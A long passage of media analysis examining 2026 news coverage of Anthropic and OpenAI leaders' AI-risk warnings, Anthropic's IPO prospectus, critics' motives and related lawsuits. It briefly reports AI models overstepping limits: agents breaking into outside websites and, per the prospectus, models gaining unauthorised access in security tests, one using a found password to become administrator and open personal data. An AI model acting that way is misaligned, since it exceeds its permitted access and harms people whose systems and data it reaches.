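- Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others, and called on governments to require it of other developers.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because agreements between competitors can break antitrust law.
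- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The first step could embarrass Anthropic, since evaluators might find something wrong just before the share sale. Accepting that risk is some evidence that Amodei is sincere. But the limits on speed come only in the later steps, which depend on competitors and governments, so Anthropic could call for them without slowing down. Parmy Olson made a similar point about Altman's testimony in 2023, that a company risks little by requesting rules it is unlikely to get.

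A speed limit might even help the leading company. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival, and every developer then halves its speed. The rival would need 12 months to reach Anthropic's current level, so Anthropic would have twice as long to sell a model that nobody else can match. A ceiling on capability would have the opposite effect, because the rival could keep improving until it caught up. Amodei's phrase about limiting the rate of progress suggests a speed limit, though the essay's outline of the plan doesn't give a formula.

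Amodei acknowledged this advantage openly, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. He meant this as a point in the plan's favour, and it may well be one, since companies are more likely to accept a plan that does little harm to their business. It also makes his call for a slowdown a much weaker statement against interest than it appears. A reporter could have explained the policy interest by quoting his phrase about commercial advantage.

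Karpf (2026) came close to this argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in Tech Policy Press five days after the essay appeared. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were making the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He mainly asked who should set the pace, and he wanted it to be someone other than Amodei.

### Two Associated Press stories, 13 days apart

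An AP explainer by Alex Veiga, published early on 14 September, mostly examined whether the danger was real. Garance Burke's AP story of 27 September mostly examined why the companies were talking about it.

Veiga presented more evidence alongside the warnings than most of the reporters who covered the 2023 statements. The explainer describes the July incidents, then traces the fear back to the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and Alan Turing. Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control. Veiga says "no one knows" how reasonable such fears are. The explainer then cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, to which over 100 independent experts contributed. The report found early signs in current systems of some abilities relevant to a loss of control, but not at a level that could enable one. It called the risk "unusually ambiguous". Veiga could usefully have added that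 the report came out months before the July incidents.

The early version doesn't mention either company's share sale, or what a slowdown might do for Anthropic. Lack of space doesn't excuse these omissions. When Anthropic called for a coordinated global mechanism for slowing AI in June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in one 30-word sentence that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to sell shares and that Anthropic's sale could value it at nearly $1 trillion. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* made the same connection that month, adding that both companies had just released their most powerful models. AP has often attached a notice about its licensing deal with OpenAI to stories about the company, but the copy of the explainer published by Netscape has none.

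The explainer also seems to have mixed up its two insiders. It refers to "two former Anthropic safety researchers", but Coxon described his work as pretraining research, and Hubinger, the other insider quoted that week, hadn't left. It credits Coxon with estimating a 10% chance of human extinction within the next decade. His resignation thread contains no such estimate, but Hubinger gave one of more than 10% in his reply. Coxon may have given the 10% figure elsewhere, but his thread refers to "the end of the decade", which is about four years away rather than ten. *Fortune* wrongly stated in its headline on AP's earlier report that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for three years, when he had divided that time between Anthropic and OpenAI.

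These details affect how much weight the warnings deserve. A warning from a pretraining researcher, who helps make models more capable, is more surprising than one from a safety researcher, whose job is to look for danger. A reader who thinks Hubinger had already left won't realise that he was contradicting his current employer.

Later that morning, AP added Altman's post to the explainer. His warning does little to confirm Amodei's, because the two men ran companies with similar interests in the rules, and both were preparing to sell shares.

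Burke's story, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), opens with the question that Veiga had left out. As tech leaders warned that their systems could endanger humanity, she wrote, people were asking, "What do they have to gain?" She answered in the second paragraph that the companies might want to achieve political goals before the midterm elections in November, and that they and their investors stood to make money from the coming share sales. Two paragraphs later, she cited experts, analysts and former government evaluators as saying that the companies also appeared to want to set the terms of their own safety rules. Her approach matches AP's own stylebook guidance, which recommends that reporters show who benefits and makes money.

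How asking for a slowdown would help a company sell shares is less obvious, since investors usually pay for fast growth. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, suggested two ways in a passage that Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026) also printed. A reputation for caution could appeal to investors if the elections changed the political mood. It could also make the biggest developers look like the safest choice for investors and chipmakers, leaving smaller competitors short of money and computing power. "They’re creating a wall or a moat," he said. Rolfes follows such deals and his theory is plausible, but he was interpreting the companies' behaviour from outside.

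Burke went further than her evidence when she wrote, without attribution, that the companies "saw his post as an opportunity" to highlight their safety efforts, referring to Coxon's resignation. Reporters can't observe a company's private motives. Axios had made the opposite mistake in April by crediting Anthropic with a noble motive, reporting as fact that it was "so worried" about Mythos.

Her list of incidents is also uneven. The AI agents that hacked into outside websites, and others that interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, are relevant to whether developers can control their models. But she also included an apparent mathematical breakthrough that led to accusations of stealing mathematicians' work, a dispute that may reflect badly on a company but isn't evidence that its models are dangerous.

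### One story under three headlines

News outlets ran Burke's story under headlines that gave different first impressions of it. The full headline at ABC News and in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) continued "and seek to shape how it's controlled", which gives the warning and the policy interest about equal weight. The Daily News in Iron Mountain, Michigan, ran the story as Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives unclear* (2026). That headline is more cautious than the story, which suggests several motives by its second paragraph. The Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News left the alarm out of its headline and kept only the attempt to shape the rules.

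Hürriyet Daily News also shortened the text, cutting the replies from Anthropic and OpenAI and the views of President Trump and David Sacks. It kept Rolfes and the former OpenAI employee Sarah Shoker, so its readers got the accusation without the defence. In 2023, newspapers that ran an early or shortened story about Altman's testimony were more likely to leave out the critics. Cutting a story for length can therefore make a source with a stake in the story look better or worse.

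### *Fortune*, KIRO 7 and Fox Business

Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, written for *Fortune*'s leadership newsletter, treated the warnings as a moral dilemma. She used the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving an institution that is going astray) and "voice" (staying to change it). She observed that the longer someone takes part in a system before calling it dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from an attempt at absolution. It is fair to ask which of these applies to Coxon, and few reporters ask this of people who resign.

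Umoh was tougher on the executives than her sympathetic tone suggests. She pointed out that the limits Amodei proposed depended on the whole industry rather than on Anthropic alone, and argued that a warning must eventually lead a company to act differently. But she didn't mention Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, the one thing it had promised to do by itself. She mentioned commercial competition but not the share sales. *Fortune* had its own interest, since the newsletter twice directed readers to its editor-in-chief's exclusive interview with Altman.

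Television and business news sites gave the executives' own words more prominence. The Seattle station KIRO 7 used the headline *Tech leaders openly share their concerns about AI* (2026) and embedded posts by Altman and Amodei near the top. "Openly share" suggests a confession, which is the candor frame. Embedding a post guarantees an accurate quotation, but it also gives a company's prepared statement the most prominent place in the story, and both posts broke off partway through. Fox Business also put the warning in its headline and attributed it to the two chief executives, so readers could at least see that it came from people who sell AI.

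The table applies the six questions to four of the longer texts.

| Question | Veiga (early version) | Umoh | Burke | Hürriyet Daily News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker identified as the maker? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Financial interest? | No | Only as competition | Yes, second paragraph | Yes, second paragraph |
| Policy interest? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| First substantial quotation from someone without the executives' stake | International AI Safety Report, paragraph 22 | Coxon, paragraph 2 | Shoker, paragraph 10 | Shoker, paragraph 7 |
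| Check on the claim? | Incidents and an expert report | None | Incidents | Incidents |
| Dominant frame | Candor | Mixed | Lobbying | Lobbying |

Combining Veiga's and Burke's stories would have made a very good report, with Veiga's better evidence about the danger and Burke's better account of who might profit from it. Both stories came from the same agency in the same month, but a newspaper that ran only one gave its readers half of what they needed.

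### Critics from opposite sides

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now a fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, told Burke that talk of existential risk was pushing aside existing dangers. Her main example was military AI: "These systems are already used to kill people." Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on readers don't settle whether she is right, because she was talking about what companies and officials choose to discuss.

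Her complaint fits some of her examples better than others. Burke's summary of her view lists data centres, surveillance, warfare and uncontrolled hacking incidents among the subjects that the companies would rather avoid. But Amodei had given a hacking incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down, so he can hardly have been using talk of catastrophe to distract people from it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, made a related criticism in an interview with The Intercept. She was discussing Pentagon contracts under which AI companies would forecast the risks of their own products, not the calls for a slowdown. According to the AI Now Institute, she said that letting companies report their own risks is a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes". She wanted independent assessment instead.

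Amodei's embedded evaluators would partly meet that demand, depending on who chooses and pays them. He compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. Anthropic's evaluators would depend on the company's promise until a law required their presence. Amodei named METR as an example of a group that could do the job. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and could gain work and influence from his plan, which is a reason for reporters to seek a second opinion on that incident too.

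President Trump and David Sacks opposed the calls. Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase implying that people make a living from the fear. But ABC7 linked to a report headlined "Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development".

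All these critics thought somebody was gaining from the warnings, but they wanted different policies. Khlaaf and Karpf wanted people outside the companies to have more power over them, while Trump and Sacks wanted few new rules. They also disagreed about the danger. Karpf was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine, but Trump said there was nothing to be concerned about. A reporter can correctly write that critics on the left and right doubt the companies' motives, but readers may then think these critics also agree that the danger is exaggerated.

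Some of the critics also had a stake in the outcome, including Sacks, a venture capitalist. Burke reported that AI had been a major driver of American economic growth and that Trump had made deals with technology companies that tied the economy more closely to their success, so a slowdown could hurt him politically. In October, KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) described venture capitalists and AI founders as "ebullient" about the White House's hands-off approach. A story that discloses Amodei's interest should also disclose Sacks's, or readers will think Sacks is neutral.

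Daniel Castro's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) opened with Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings and then, as its title indicates, argued for safety measures that would not slow development. Readers can judge that argument without knowing whether Amodei is sincere, so opponents of a slowdown didn't have to attack anyone's motives.

### How the companies and their defenders replied

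An Anthropic spokesperson told Burke that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Amodei did recommend regulation to the Senate in July 2023, and Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in 2025. This record makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented its concern to help the share sale, but the company could have wanted rules that favour it all along. Axios noted in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams that new regulation would require.

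Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. She said people want to know that AI is being developed safely, and that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of concern than an essay or a speech. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the pause lasted and what ended it. Axios had reported on 9 September that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards. Readers would need to know whether Bourgeois meant that slowdown or a later pause, and whether anyone outside OpenAI could confirm it.

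The blogger Scott Alexander, who has long argued that AI risk is serious, published the fullest defence of the companies' sincerity in October, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He called three accusations "clearly false": that the companies are advertising, that they are distracting people from present harms, and that they want regulatory capture. He argued that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be very stupid. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

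The survey is strong evidence that executives didn't invent the fear to sell shares. It can't be used to judge Amodei's forecast about the next 6 to 12 months, because the researchers weren't asked about that in 2024. Alexander's other arguments are good evidence that the warnings aren't a hoax, but they don't answer Burke's question as well. An executive who has believed in the danger since before he had a company may still time an essay to suit a share sale, or prefer the version of a slowdown that protects his lead.

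Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. He argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If he is right, the public needs to know what those builders are doing, and the list gives reporters specific promises to check. They could begin by asking whether the evaluators he promised in September had started work, and whether Anthropic had refused them anything.

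## Executives' warnings in a share sale and in court

When Dario Amodei forecast in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet, he risked embarrassment but probably not a lawsuit from investors. Six weeks later, Anthropic had to describe dangers like this in a prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue if a prospectus misleads them. Around the same time, chatbot subscribers, nonprofits and a federal agency were using other legal means to challenge what AI companies had said or done about risk.

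### Why a company tells investors what could go wrong

American law requires a company selling shares to explain the main risks of buying them. A fact belongs in the prospectus if it is material, which means a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers can sue the company if the final prospectus contains a false material statement or omits a fact that investors need to avoid being misled, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors, the officers who signed, and the banks that managed the sale, but these defendants can avoid liability by showing that they investigated carefully.

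The law also restricts publicity that could stimulate demand for the shares before the sale. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) briefly announced that it had sent a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and cited the rule that permits such notices. Amodei published his long essay about catastrophe three months later, before the prospectus was public. An essay about danger doesn't look like an advertisement for shares, unless one accepts the critics' theory that warnings of danger increase demand.

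The State of AI, a news site, argued in September that the prospectus would change how much weight Anthropic's warnings deserved. It said that talking about existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for the company because it set Anthropic's products apart, but that officers and directors would now have to sign their names to the warnings.

A company can be held liable for leaving out a danger or misstating a fact, but it risks very little by listing a danger that it considers remote, and the warning helps its legal defence if the danger materialises. A company that put the chance of extinction at one in a million and a company that put it at one in five could both have reason to mention it, so readers can infer little from the mention about how likely a company thinks extinction is.

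Statements about past events are more informative, because a company can get them wrong. American appeals courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as possible when it has already happened. That may be why Anthropic included the details that Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic had reported three models in July, so it had either found another case or counted differently.

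The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime. A reporter therefore can't cite the filing as official confirmation that AI is dangerous.

### Amodei's forecasts beside the prospectus

Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October. Reporters most often quoted its statement that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The AP story *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported the circumstances that Anthropic singled out, including misuse and a high degree of autonomy. *Fortune*'s *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) added that Anthropic acknowledged the concern existed "within our organization".

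Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. In September, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as The State of AI reported. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei the same month whether he earnestly believed this. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, complained that Amodei changed the subject. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he said the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

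| Speaker or document | What might happen | How likely or how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's personal estimate | AI destroys humanity | 10–25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | More than 10% within a decade |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | AI agents become able to take over the internet | 6 to 12 months |
| Amodei to Cooper, September 2026 | Things go wrong | "Not all that high" |
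| Prospectus, October 2026 | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Possible |

The passages that Ortutay, Mills and Nolan quote from the prospectus contain no probabilities or dates. A lawyer would have good reasons to leave out such specifics. A plaintiff can compare a number with the company's internal estimates, but a statement that something "could" happen is almost never false. Amodei's 10–25% is also his own opinion, and other directors may disagree with it. The vaguer wording therefore doesn't show that he was exaggerating in public, but an investor who read only those passages wouldn't have known how worried he was.

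A prospectus also presents dangers as risks to the business. Anthropic warned that an accident caused by any developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business", Ortutay reported. In September Amodei had asked governments for new rules. The two statements are compatible, since a company must tell investors about the cost even of rules it wants, and reporters can use them to show the company's interest in policy in its own words. In another passage, quoted by Nolan, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from one catastrophic AI incident.

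Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors, and called for a second kind of prospectus. The complaint is fair, but it is really about securities law, which protects people who might lose money on the shares.

Some passages are frightening mainly to readers who work out what they mean in plain terms. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a sarcastic newsletter post, quotes Anthropic's admission that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. Amodei had given such an acceleration as his first reason for slowing down.

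Mills called the filing "unusually candid" compared with those of other companies selling shares, most of which don't mention human extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, compared it with what Anthropic says elsewhere, and thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Both judgements can be correct, since they rest on different comparisons.

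Mowshowitz also found a tension that matters more than the tone. By his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. As in Amodei's essay, it would pace development only if the whole industry did. In the prospectus, Anthropic adds that it thinks it would lose the race if it slowed down alone.

### How reporters read the filing

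News outlets covered Anthropic's IPO filing before it was public. On 10 September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would handle "a doozy of a risk factor". By the end of the month, The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had reported wording from the draft. The article included Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% under the photograph, so readers saw a number alongside the company's careful language.

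When the full document came out, many reporters focused on the length of its risk section. A chart in Mills's article shows 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 for Meta, which sold its first shares in 2012. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Length is poor evidence of how worried a company is about catastrophe, because the same section covers computing contracts, key staff and opposition to data centres. The second-longest section in the chart, at 50,400 words, is from the quantum computing company Quantinuum.

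| Question | Ortutay (AP) | Mills (Axios) |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker identified as the maker? | Yes | Yes |
| Financial interest? | Yes, including risk as a "selling point" | Yes, as pressure to outdo competitors |
| Policy interest? | Partly, in the cost of regulation | No |
| First quotation from someone outside Anthropic | An investment strategist, paragraph 21 | None |
| Check on the claim? | None | None |
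| Dominant frame | Mixed | Candor |

Ortutay connected Amodei's forecast about the internet to the filing and the share sale, which AP's early explainer in September had failed to do. She wrote that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, was in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point", but that sentence comes in the 19th of 22 paragraphs. Her only outside source, Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research, praised the transparency of American markets and didn't discuss whether the dangers were real.

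Mills was better on how commercial pressure could clash with safety. She called the document "candid", a strange word for something the law required. As she herself noted, every company going public must list its risks, so listing them honestly isn't a confession.

Both reporters also turned a statement about the AI industry into an admission about Anthropic, a small change that could matter in court. The phrase about humanity, as Ortutay quotes it, refers to advanced AI systems in general, but she introduced it as a possible threat from Anthropic's "products", and Mills called it a warning about the company's "own technology". The headline summary of ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) made the same change. The paraphrase is reasonable, since Anthropic builds such systems and discussed harm by its own models elsewhere in the filing.

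### The largest share sale on record

Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, and they began trading on 19 November. AP's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that they rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to *Fortune*.

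Investors therefore had more than three weeks to read that the technology might threaten humanity, and they still bought the shares. As with Anthropic's fundraising in February, this doesn't show that the warnings attracted them. Buyers could also see fast-growing revenue, and the share price moves too much from week to week to show what they thought of one paragraph.

By then the press routinely mentioned the danger and the sale together, but linked them in different ways. CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* treated the danger as an obstacle, describing the company as "barreling ahead" with the offering despite concerns about AI going rogue. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) presented it as something for investors to weigh. After the listing, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's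 culture clash*, presented fear of AI as Anthropic's founding idea and reported that the newly public company was losing allies who had helped to build it. Only Ortutay, who suggested that risk helps to sell the company, gave readers a reason why its head might gain from sounding worried.

The cover of the prospectus shows that Amodei and his six co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Nolan reported in October that Anthropic listed Amodei's reputation as a risk to the business, so the company was telling investors that what people think of him affects the value of their shares.

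### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit whose extinction statement Amodei had signed in 2023, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and of using its safety branding "to court investors, employees, and the public".

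Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, written for The Next Web, lists three charges from the organisers' announcement:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but pitches it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, by dropping its promises to pause on its own.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

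Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the first charge. The statement's second charge, that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, is hard to reconcile with a policy that announces the change and gives a reason. The old version committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In the new one, Anthropic says that catastrophic risk depends on several developers and calls this "a collective action problem". The reasoning is coherent but also convenient, like the argument Demis Hassabis gave for refusing to sign the 2023 pause letter. The critics are right that a promise to stop is worth more if it doesn't depend on competitors stopping too.

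The third charge varies between documents. The statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which could mean too much regulation or too little. That ambiguity probably helped to gather signatures. Soares signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Because each of them may read the phrase differently, their agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is.

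Constantin's headline leads with "Nobel and Turing winners". Judea Pearl won his Turing Award for work on AI, but Oliver Hart won his Nobel prize in economics. Some signers also have commercial interests that are not fully clear from their titles. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models that compete with Anthropic's. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Hendrycks became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 for a symbolic one-dollar salary. Most of the roughly 90 people named on the site are academics, writers or campaigners with no rival product, so these interests don't discredit the statement.

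The headline of Combs (2026), *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, links the share sale to the danger by quoting critics. In most coverage since 2023, by contrast, executives warned of the danger and critics suggested a motive for the warnings.

### Three legal uses of a warning

If a chief executive says, "AI could threaten humanity, and the whole industry should slow down," the company may have to disclose the threat to investors in a prospectus. A plaintiff who wants to stop AI development will quote the warning about humanity as an admission. A customer who suspects collusion will quote the call to slow down, because competitors who agree to slow down have agreed to compete less.

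Chatbot subscribers were the first to make that last argument. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, as AP reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Antitrust law generally requires proof of an agreement, and four executives who independently reach the same opinion haven't made one, even if they all announce it in the same week. American courts usually protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition, but that protection wouldn't cover private arrangements to slow down.

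AP reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and that Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Amodei's request was more cautious, but a plaintiff could cite it as a sign that he knew the talks might be illegal. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

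On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, which is nearly the opposite of what the subscribers want. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

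Courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own words against it, even if they didn't seem damaging at the time. But winning with a quotation is much harder than getting it into evidence. "AI could kill everyone" is an opinion about the future, and a judge would want to know what these companies are doing now that is unfair. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must also show that they lost money or property. An advocacy group can sometimes do this by pointing to staff time it had to divert.

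If the developers agreed among themselves to stop, they would satisfy the nonprofits but give the subscribers the evidence their case lacks. Neither suit seems to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is still conducting an investigation that it began in the summer. In mid-October, it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said that the investigation could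 lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. It reportedly asked about how the companies have treated customers, so it would be wrong to write that the government is investigating whether the warnings of extinction are true. The warnings could still matter, because a company that has talked openly about danger can say that it hid nothing, and an investigator can ask why it sold the same product as safe.

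### Careful or silent

If someone repairs a staircase after an accident, US federal courts don't let the injured person use the repair as proof of negligence, partly so that owners won't hesitate to make repairs. No such rule protects an executive who warns about a product. If the nonprofits win with the help of old interviews, other companies' lawyers will probably advise their clients to say less about risks in interviews.

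So far the leaders have kept speaking publicly about AI risk. Five days after the subscribers sued, Altman and Amodei both addressed the UN Security Council on the subject, and in November Amodei published a second essay on pacing. The speeches and the essay called for government action, the kind of speech that antitrust law is least likely to punish. The vague answer to Cooper may reflect legal caution, but executives also gave vague answers long before anyone sued them.

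Legal pressure probably affects executives' forecasts differently from companies' disclosures of incidents. Amodei has no general duty to tell an interviewer his estimate of the chance of extinction, and he can stop giving it. Anthropic could not so easily leave a break-in by its own models out of its prospectus, because omitting a material fact would have exposed it to lawsuits. Reporters may therefore get fewer striking quotations from the heads of listed AI companies and more facts from their filings. Anthropic must now update its risk factors in every annual report, so a reporter can compare each year's wording with the last and ask Amodei about any sentence the company has removed.
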